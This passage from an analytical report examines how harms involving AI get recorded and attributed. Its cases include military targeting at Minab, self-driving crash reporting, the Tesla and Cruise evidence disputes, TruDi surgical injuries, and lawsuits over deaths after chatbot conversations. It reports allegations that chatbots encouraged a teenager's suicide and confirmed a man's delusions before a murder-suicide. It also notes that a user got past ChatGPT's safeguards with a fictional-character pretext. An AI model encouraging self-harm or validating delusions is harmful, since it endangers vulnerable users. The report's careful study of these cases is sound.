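Militaries have good reasons to keep much of this secret. A published target file could show an enemy which sites US intelligence had found and how. Knowing how Maven recognizes targets would help an enemy fool it. If Iran learned that analysts rarely recheck certain buildings, it could move weapons into them. Witnesses may also speak more freely in a private inquiry. An official told CNN that the Minab inquiry took longer because the failures went back years, according to KEYT, a local broadcaster that carried the story.

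US officials could also reasonably worry about how Iran would use a partial admission. The human rights group Amnesty International found that the Iranian authorities had exploited the victims' families for propaganda.

These are strong reasons to withhold images, sources and technical settings, but much weaker reasons to refuse to say whether Maven recommended the school as a target, since the Pentagon's AI chief has described Maven in public. The US was more open after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, when the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details of the operation within a month. Bloomberg's sources said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the Minab report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. If so, at least part of the delay was unrelated to protecting intelligence.

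The EU's AI Act would not force disclosure in a case like this, even by a European army. It will require civilian providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A company that also sells its system for civilian work must still follow the act for that work. The laws of war and national rules on military inquiries still apply, but they don't create a public register of AI failures.

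### How facts still get out

Physical evidence was the quickest way to attribute the strike at Minab, even though Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Videos and satellite images were enough to identify the weapon, which pointed to the US. This kind of evidence can show within days who fired a missile, but it is nearly useless for finding out what software the planners used.

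Almost everything the public knows about the target data and the use of AI comes from leaks. The leaks came quickly, but readers can't check them, and the sources may want to protect a programme or a career, or may know only their own part of the story. One of The Washington Post's sources said the military had listed the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether the US had confused the two.

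Legislators can ask for records that journalists can't get, but so far they have received little. In March, about 120 House Democrats signed a letter organized by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow that asked whether Maven had identified the school. *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm* calls the reply "completely unacceptable" and accuses Hegseth of refusing to answer. In July, Senator Warren (2026), also a Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI companies for classified work while telling Congress and the public almost nothing about how it used their tools.

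The military's own investigators are the most likely to have seen the logs. But Centcom carried out the strike, commissioned the inquiry, received its findings in April and then reviewed them. In March, eight UN experts called for an independent investigation, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Outside investigators could study the site if Iran let them in, but they would need American cooperation to see what Maven had recommended.

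A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee, rather than to the public, within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared the report finished. Officials had told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been all but complete for months, but in October the Pentagon's official position was that it was still going on.

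## Road crashes and surgical injuries

Members of Congress have spent months asking whether AI helped pick the school in Minab as a target. By contrast, when a self-driving car crashes on an American road, the company that makes or operates it usually has days or weeks to tell a federal regulator whether the automation was on. American device makers and hospitals must also report injuries linked to surgical devices. Many of these devices now contain AI, but the reports don't reliably show whether the AI contributed to the injury.

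The road rules therefore produce much better records of AI involvement, but they don't establish what the software did wrong. In two well-known cases, the company also failed to hand over the most important part of the record.

### The 30-second rule

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes involving automation. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, parts suppliers, truck makers and developers of self-driving software. Private owners, independent dealers and government bodies don't have to report.

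The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver a second before impact. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributed to a collision between two other cars.

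Reports are due within five days for crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies to crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and reports of less serious crashes are due by the middle of the following month.

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't checked the claim or disagrees with it. This rule is sensible because a company that had to report only the crashes its software caused would first have to judge its own product.

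The 2025 version eased several reporting duties. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that companies got more time to report the worst crashes, which they previously had to report within a day. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies also no longer have to send updates when they have nothing new to add, two companies no longer both have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it, and some minor crashes no longer have to be reported.

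Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three answers in their crash reports confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA can refuse, but it redacts the answers while it decides. An outsider can therefore learn that the automation was on and still lack the facts to judge whether it made a mistake.

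The records are also much weaker for Level 2 systems. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may then learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Ranking carmakers by their Level 2 reports could therefore easily make the company with the best data look the most dangerous.

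### How much the crash rate fell

Crash reports for automated driving systems are complete enough to calculate a rough crash rate. Mengesha and colleagues found that it fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025.

The mileage is the weak part, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles travel. For 2024, the researchers used running totals from an industry association, which claimed 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025, and assumed steady growth in between. The association's figures stopped there, so for the rest of 2025 they used Waymo's announcements of its 100 millionth mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026, which imply about 170 million miles by the end of December.

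The researchers then scaled Waymo's total up to the whole industry. Waymo had driven about 49% of the industry's miles by May 2025 and accounted for 68% of the crash reports, and they used the average of the two as its share. The share of crash reports is a poor guide to mileage because it matches Waymo's share of the miles only if Waymo crashes exactly as often per mile as its competitors do, and nobody can know that without the mileage.

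The crash rate depends heavily on which figure is used for Waymo's share. If the share was 49%, the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025 and had about 4.4 crashes per million miles. If it was 68%, the industry drove about 137 million miles and had about 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both rates are below 9.4.

The 2025 rule change makes the comparison less reliable. Since 16 June 2025, companies haven't had to report a crash in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car and the damage was $1,000 or less. The new order also cut duplicate reports. Both changes reduce the number of reports without preventing any crashes.

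The rule change is very unlikely to explain the whole fall if the researchers' estimate of 187 million miles for 2025 is right. At the earlier rate of 9.4 crashes per million miles, companies would have had about 1,760 crashes to report, roughly 740 more than the 1,021 they reported. To account for that gap, the new rules would have had to remove more than three quarters of the crashes after mid-June from the reports, assuming crashes were spread evenly over the year. With the lowest mileage estimate, they would have had to remove only about 38%, which is easier to believe. Crashes per mile probably fell, but perhaps by much less than the headline figures suggest.

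Neither rate measures how often the software caused a crash. Both count a crash in which a speeding driver hits a driverless taxi at a red light the same way as one in which the taxi runs the light.

### Crash data that companies did not hand over

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove through a red light and a stop sign in Florida at about 62 miles per hour. Its driver, George McGee, was reaching for his phone. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A Miami jury heard the resulting case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in 2025.

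The plaintiffs wanted to know what Autopilot had detected before the crash. After a crash, a Tesla creates a file of what its cameras and software recorded, which the company calls a collision snapshot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard*, the car tries to send this file to Tesla over the mobile network and deletes its copy once the upload succeeds. This routine deletion can leave the manufacturer with the only copy that anyone can easily read.

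Tesla maintained that the data could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from wrecked Teslas. According to The Washington Post's account, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), the hacker plugged in a copy of the car's Autopilot memory and within minutes found the data, which had been marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the data moments after the crash.

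The snapshot showed what the car's cameras had picked up, including Benavides Leon herself, according to The Spokesman-Review. The hacker turned the data into an annotated video. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes how Autopilot plots a path in the video straight through the parked vehicle that the couple were standing beside. Red Hot Cyber's *Tesla under fire* reports that Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that Tesla had meant to hide anything. The upload record is good evidence that Tesla had the file, but it doesn't show why the company failed to produce it.

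In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the car news site Electrek. Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, rather than any defect in the car, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

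A database could fairly list the crash as an Autopilot incident whoever wins the appeal, because Autopilot was on. It took more than six years, a lawsuit and a hacker's help to get a public finding on how much Autopilot was to blame, although Tesla had received the data almost immediately. Most injured people couldn't pursue a carmaker for that long. NHTSA's order didn't exist in 2019, and it might not have helped much if it had, because it requires a company to fill in a form, not to hand over the snapshot.

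A company can also leave the worst part of a crash out of its report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its early public statements and its first report to NHTSA.

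The public learned of it on 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had at first shown it only footage that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had planned to play the video without explaining it, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and then admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, for which it paid another $500,000.

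The crash was in the news within a day, but it took 22 days for the public to learn that the Cruise taxi had dragged the victim. The software was most clearly responsible for the dragging. Without that fact, the public record would have described a hit-and-run by a human driver, followed by a taxi that couldn't stop in time. Cruise had filed a report, so a regulator who only counted reports would have seen nothing wrong.

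Under the current order, companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The penalties are a serious deterrent only if companies expect NHTSA to find out. In Cruise's case, video made discovery likely.

### Sinus surgery with the TruDi system

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold it for about three years before adding machine learning in 2021. A 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, compared the reports about TruDi that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after the change.

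Before AI was added to the TruDi surgical navigation system, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of those cases TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

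Two patients had strokes after alleged damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022, and doctors later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had surgery in May 2023. Both sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Fernihough's suit also claims that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify these claims.

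Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right about what the reports can show, but its broader claim goes further than the public evidence. The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from eight reports in about three years to 100 in about four, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed. Hospitals may also have become more willing to report problems once they heard about the lawsuits, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event.

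It's also unclear whether the AI performed the task that allegedly went wrong. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest safe path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports concern the position of an instrument, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software might have interfered with the tracking, or a surgeon might have followed a bad path it calculated, but a fault in the older tracking equipment could have led to the same reports.

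The lawsuits don't distinguish between these explanations. The two operations shared a surgeon as well as the device. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, and Fernihough's suit claims that he warned the company about problems before it added the AI. Reuters could not establish whether he did. Some of the evidence is in the courts' files, but protective orders keep it from the public.

An investigator would want to know which software version was running, whether the AI feature was on, and what the screen showed just before the injury. If TruDi saved the positions it displayed, engineers could compare them with scans of the damaged artery. Until someone publishes such evidence, it is reasonable to record these as alleged rather than established AI injuries.

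### What device reports leave out

The FDA publishes reports like these in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

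For both MAUDE and the NHTSA data, companies have to report incidents before anyone has proved the cause, the public sees redacted accounts, and nobody has to report how often people used the product without trouble. The two differ mainly in the information they collect about automation.

| | NHTSA's order | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash of a specified severity with automation on | A death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device |
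| How a reader finds the AI cases | The report form asks which type of automation was on | By checking device names against a separate list and reading the descriptions |
| What is missing | Miles driven; sometimes the software version and the account of the crash | Number of uses; often whether an AI feature was running |
| Who may never hear of the event | Makers of privately owned Level 2 cars | Makers, if the hospital doesn't connect the injury with the device |

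Reuters had to pick out the reports about AI devices itself, using the FDA's list of 1,357 authorized devices that use AI. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of those, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

Neither number measures injuries caused by AI. The larger number would include a device that contains AI but failed because of a broken cable. The smaller number could include ordinary software bugs, and it would miss cases in which a doctor blamed the hardware or herself because she couldn't see that the software was wrong. The FDA's list is also incomplete, because the agency built it by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms.

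The number of failures attributed to AI can change greatly after an investigation. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the others on the way the data was displayed. A researcher reading the database could therefore count 16 AI failures, while Medtronic counts one. Medtronic has an interest in the lower number and declined to explain each case fully, so the correct number could be anywhere in between.

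Recalls give somewhat firmer evidence, since they usually mean the manufacturer or the FDA decided a product needed fixing. In a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorized the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. This suggests some AI devices reach hospitals too early. But a company can recall an AI device for a fault that has nothing to do with AI, so the recalls don't show how often the AI itself failed.

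Better testing before sale would make the injury reports easier to interpret. The FDA doesn't require makers of most AI devices to test them on patients, and many makers get approval by citing an earlier device that had no AI. If nobody measured how often TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place before and after the 2021 change, there is no baseline to compare the reports with.

The FDA also has fewer people who could work this out. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for assessing such devices were laid off or accepted offers to leave in 2025, current and former staff told Reuters. A spokesman for the health department said the agency was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products.

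### When a doctor asks a chatbot

People can search for TruDi by name, but a doctor's use of a general chatbot on a phone may leave no record in the patient's file.

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a chatbot how to adjust a drug for a patient with failing kidneys. The answer is wrong, she prescribes too much, and the patient is badly hurt. The file shows the drug, the dose, the time and her name. The hospital investigates and finds a prescribing error, which is correct but leaves out the chatbot's role. Nobody is likely to send a report to MAUDE, because no medical device appears to have been involved.

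Proof of what happened may exist in the chatbot company's logs and in the doctor's own account. But the company doesn't know that its answer was used in a patient's care, and the patient doesn't know that the doctor consulted a chatbot. Only the doctor can easily connect the conversation to the patient. She may not come forward, because using the chatbot broke hospital rules or because she fears that a lawyer will use it against her. She may also have asked it a dozen questions that day and forgotten this one.

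Even if she confessed fully, investigators might not know what role the chatbot played. She might have made the same mistake from memory, or misread a correct answer. Investigators would need the exact conversation to find out, and she may have deleted it.

Other uses of AI in medicine are easier to trace. Many doctors now use it to transcribe patient notes, according to Reuters. A hospital that buys such a tool knows which doctors have it and can ask the supplier for its records. If the tool writes down the wrong drug, the mistake is visible in the file, though once the doctor has signed the note, the mistake may look like her own.

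Unrecorded use could also hide how large a problem is. If a chatbot gives 200 doctors in 150 hospitals the same wrong advice about a dose, each hospital sees one or two mistakes and may retrain the doctor responsible. Someone comparing prescriptions across all 150 hospitals might notice the same unusual dose appearing repeatedly. That would be a good reason to suspect a common source, but the source could equally be a misprinted guideline or faulty ordering software.

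Hospitals could learn more by copying the idea behind the 30-second rule. Their internal incident forms could ask whether anyone had consulted an AI tool before the decision that led to the harm, without asking whether the tool was to blame. Unlike a self-driving car, which records whether its automation was on, a hospital would have to rely on the doctor's memory and honesty. Doctors would be more likely to answer truthfully if admitting they had used an AI tool didn't automatically get them into trouble.

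## Deaths after conversations with chatbots

When someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, the conversations are often still on a phone, word for word and with dates, whereas a doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot may leave no sign of it in the patient's file. If someone looks for the transcript, it usually shows whether an AI system was involved. It's much harder to tell whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

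### The Raine and Garcia lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his phone for an explanation. They expected to find one in his messages or on social media, but found months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had started using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it that November.

The parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, 137 days after the death, and used the conversations as evidence. According to Courthouse News, they say that ChatGPT went from homework assistant to "suicide coach". They allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.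 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

OpenAI had a record of the conversations but no obvious way of knowing that the user had died. His parents learned about the conversations only by searching his phone.

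OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to trusted people and crisis resources more than 100 times (in the United States, anyone can call or text 988). It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had found information about suicide on a website and at least one other AI platform, and that he had got around ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming to be developing a fictional character. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

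No court is known to have decided who is right. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with similar ones in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge could take over. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

Press counts of these cases are a poor guide to the number of deaths. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 wrongful death suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits over mental health harms, only some of which involve suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the request to group the cases, which identifies wrongful death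 claims in five of the eight cases it discusses.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024 after a months-long relationship with a persona on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued about eight months later. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead and treated the app as a product. That mattered because, according to Futurism, product liability claims can succeed against products but not services. In January 2026 CNN reported that Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, had agreed to settle with her and other families. The death is widely known as a case of AI harm, but no jury decided whether the chatbot caused it.

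### Whether the death would have happened anyway

Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same transcript. The family can cite replies that seem to encourage Adam, and OpenAI can cite the crisis resources ChatGPT gave him and what he wrote about his past. Neither set of passages shows what he would have done without a chatbot, or with one that ended the conversation. The transcript's account of Adam also comes only from what he typed. If he misled ChatGPT about why he was asking, as OpenAI says, his other statements may be unreliable too, including those about his history that OpenAI cites.

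Excerpts are especially easy to misread. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, including Setzer's death. It notes that a long relationship with a chatbot can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. An investigator therefore needs the whole history, which can run to thousands of messages. The researchers listed overreliance or misleadingly human-like design as the main failure in Setzer's case, but they avoid causal claims. Even classifying the failures was difficult, and two researchers who did so independently for a sample of 150 incidents reached only moderate agreement.

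Clinicians sometimes carry out a psychological autopsy, interviewing relatives and reading records to reconstruct a person's last months. This can reveal other causes, such as illness or a recent loss, but the conclusion still depends on judgement.

Some people would die by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and hundreds of thousands of Americans probably discuss suicide with a chatbot in a typical week. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide, and those cases are very unlikely to appear in a lawsuit or a database.

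The same chatbot conversations can raise separate causal questions about different deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI, which asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's suit because of her estate's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, partly because ChatGPT's roles in the two deaths are different questions. A court could find that it caused one death and not the other. His estate says that neither death would have happened without ChatGPT, though its complaint also mentions his divorce and his struggles with alcohol.

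### Which deaths come to light

A relative usually has to get into the dead person's phone or account first. A teenager's parents may know the passcode, but the sister of a man who lived alone may not.

The chat history must also survive. OpenAI's usual policy is to remove a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. If someone cleared the history before dying, a relative or a court could find nothing a few months later.

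Whoever finds the conversations must then be willing to publish them or sue. Either can be painful. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of the people who attended. Many families would understandably rather keep the conversations private.

This selection could give a false picture of who is at risk. Mengesha and colleagues note that most high-profile cases involve teenagers. Teenagers may well be more vulnerable, but they also tend to have parents who can open their phones and are determined to find out what happened. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the people who died in the five wrongful death cases in San Francisco were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

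Publicity about one death can prompt other families to check whether a chatbot was involved in theirs. Ten weeks after the Raines sued, two legal organizations filed seven more suits against OpenAI on one day. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the users in those cases had died by suicide. The same organizations represent the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon on 22 April 2026. His parents sued in San Francisco that October. A family that can't find an American lawyer is much less likely to get its case on the record.

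Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. This suggests the conversations affected his thinking, but he had also decided to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius, so the idea could have come from a book.

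State attorneys general may uncover cases that families can't, because they can demand documents without waiting for a relative to find a transcript. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The standard American death certificate has no field for chatbot use. Whoever completes the form gives the medical causes, the manner of death and, for an injury, a short description of how it happened. That description could mention a chatbot, but national statistics sort suicides by method and would not show it. The form already has a question about whether tobacco contributed to the death. A similar question about chatbots is possible and would give more complete information, but a coroner who had never seen the dead person's phone would have to answer "unknown".

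An inquest can examine a person's online life in more depth. In 2022 an English coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had died almost five years earlier. Police in Lebanon may have made a comparable finding about a chatbot. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family, police investigators identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor in his death. The police report would be much better evidence than the family's account of it.

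### Millions of conversations and 12 database entries

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count harmful conversations rather than deaths. For conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they estimated how often the chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it. Of the AI Incident Database's 12 matches for 2025, six concerned particular people and the other six described safety tests or broad patterns. Its two matches for 2024 were both individual suicides.

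The researchers estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They combined several partial figures because no company publishes these totals.

| Step | Figures used | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million in January 2024, rising to 243 million in December 2025 | ChatGPT's worldwide use grew steadily between known dates; about 18% of its users are American; its share of web traffic shows its share of all chatbot users |
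| Share of users with a relevant conversation each week | 0.15% | OpenAI's October 2025 figure for ChatGPT applies to every chatbot throughout both years |
| Relevant conversations per year | 4 million in 2024, 12 million in 2025 | Each of these users has one such conversation a week |
| Share with a bad response | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's tests of its default models show how every chatbot behaves in real conversations |

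The assumption in the last row is probably the weakest. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% rate may be much too high for ordinary ones. OpenAI also published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the rate for early 2024 is a guess. Other assumptions could make the estimate too low, because the 0.15% covers only users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a person in distress may have several conversations in a week.

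If the estimates are right, the number of relevant conversations tripled while the share with a bad response fell by almost half. The researchers have medium confidence in this result.

Their yearly total of bad conversations rose from 2024 to 2025, but a rough calculation from the same inputs gives a sharp fall within 2025, from about 640,000 in July to 130,000 in December. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

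The database has one entry for every 330,000 or so harmful conversations (4 million divided by 12). This ratio doesn't measure the share of chatbot-linked deaths that the public hears about, because very few of these conversations end in a death. Even if every suicide in the country had followed a different one of these conversations, about 99% of the conversations would not have ended in a suicide.

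The recognition probability for deaths depends on how often the conversations contribute to a death, which nobody knows. Suppose all six individual cases in the database were deaths. If one in 10,000 of the conversations in 2025 contributed to a death, there were 400 deaths and the database captured 1.5% of them. If the rate was one in 500,000, there were eight deaths and the database captured 75%. National suicide figures probably couldn't show which rate is closer, because even 400 extra deaths would add less than 1% to the total, which can easily change by that much from year to year.

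### When police search for chatbot use

A violent crime gives police a strong reason to search a suspect's devices. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police searched his devices and announced on 7 January that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

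The recognition lag was therefore six days, compared with 137 for Adam Raine's death. The police knew whose devices to search, and the explosion had drawn worldwide attention. Nothing at the scene would have pointed to a chatbot. If he had destroyed his devices and deleted his account, the police might never have learned that he had used one unless OpenAI told them.

Even here, it isn't clear how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. A trained soldier could probably have found the same information another way.

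On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). The company did not tell the police. The victims' families claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

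By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over this one attack. They allege both that OpenAI knew of a threat and failed to report it, and that ChatGPT itself was dangerously defective. The first claim is about the company's staff and rules, so only the second alleges that an AI system contributed to the shooting. The flag on the account is weak evidence for that second claim, because it shows what the shooter discussed but not how ChatGPT's answers affected the plan.

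### Whether companies should keep conversations

AI companies could preserve much of this evidence by keeping every conversation for years, but there are strong privacy objections. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes they have only thought about. A stored conversation can leak, or a divorce lawyer or a hostile government could obtain it. It may also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to have their details stored. Someone with suicidal thoughts may not mention them if they know the company keeps the conversation. Some people could die as a result, and probably nobody would connect their deaths to the storage policy.

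Courts have already had to weigh users' privacy against the need for evidence. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news organizations suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Supporters of longer storage can reply that deletion protects companies as well as users. A family may never be able to prove that a developer ignored a warning if the developer then deleted the conversation. Courts also need only a tiny fraction of conversations, and they can control who reads them.

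One compromise would be to keep only the conversations that safety software flags. This would expose far fewer people, but it would miss cases where the harm builds slowly and no single message looks alarming. It would also make the evidence depend on the software whose failure a family may be trying to prove.

Stored conversations don't automatically become public. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the full history of the Tumbler Ridge account to stay sealed because releasing it could harm the Canadian police investigation. British Columbia's government and the local school district say sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages. They propose blacking out only the sensitive parts.

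OpenAI is using the sealed record in its defence. It says that from November 2025, use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The public can't check these claims or find out why the two sides give such different totals. OpenAI's number may leave out ChatGPT's replies or cover a shorter period. On 17 December, a judge is due to consider a request by the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* to open the records. The province's proposal seems better than sealing everything, as long as the police can ask for specific passages to stay secret.

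For most deaths, a good compromise would be to let relatives, coroners and police ask a company, soon after someone dies, to preserve that person's chat history. A court could decide later who may read it. Companies wouldn't have to store everyone's conversations. This would fail if the user had deleted the history more than a month before the request, or if nobody thought of a chatbot in time. It also wouldn't help if the person had run an open-weight model on their own computer.

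## How AI help in a biological attack would be found

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a biological attack in which AI was established to have helped, though people have asked chatbots about such attacks. According to Mediafax's Romanian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, including one who mentioned killing their parents. The company did not alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to. Other companies' chatbots received similar questions, and people familiar with those exchanges couldn't tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the software.

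The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* mentions at least five cases in which attackers consulted chatbots, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, but doesn't describe any of them as biological.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no biological attacker has had AI help. When someone dies after talking to a chatbot, relatives can start with that person's phone, but investigators of a biological attack start with sick people and a germ. They may identify the germ and its source without learning how the attacker got advice.

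### The anthrax letters of 2001

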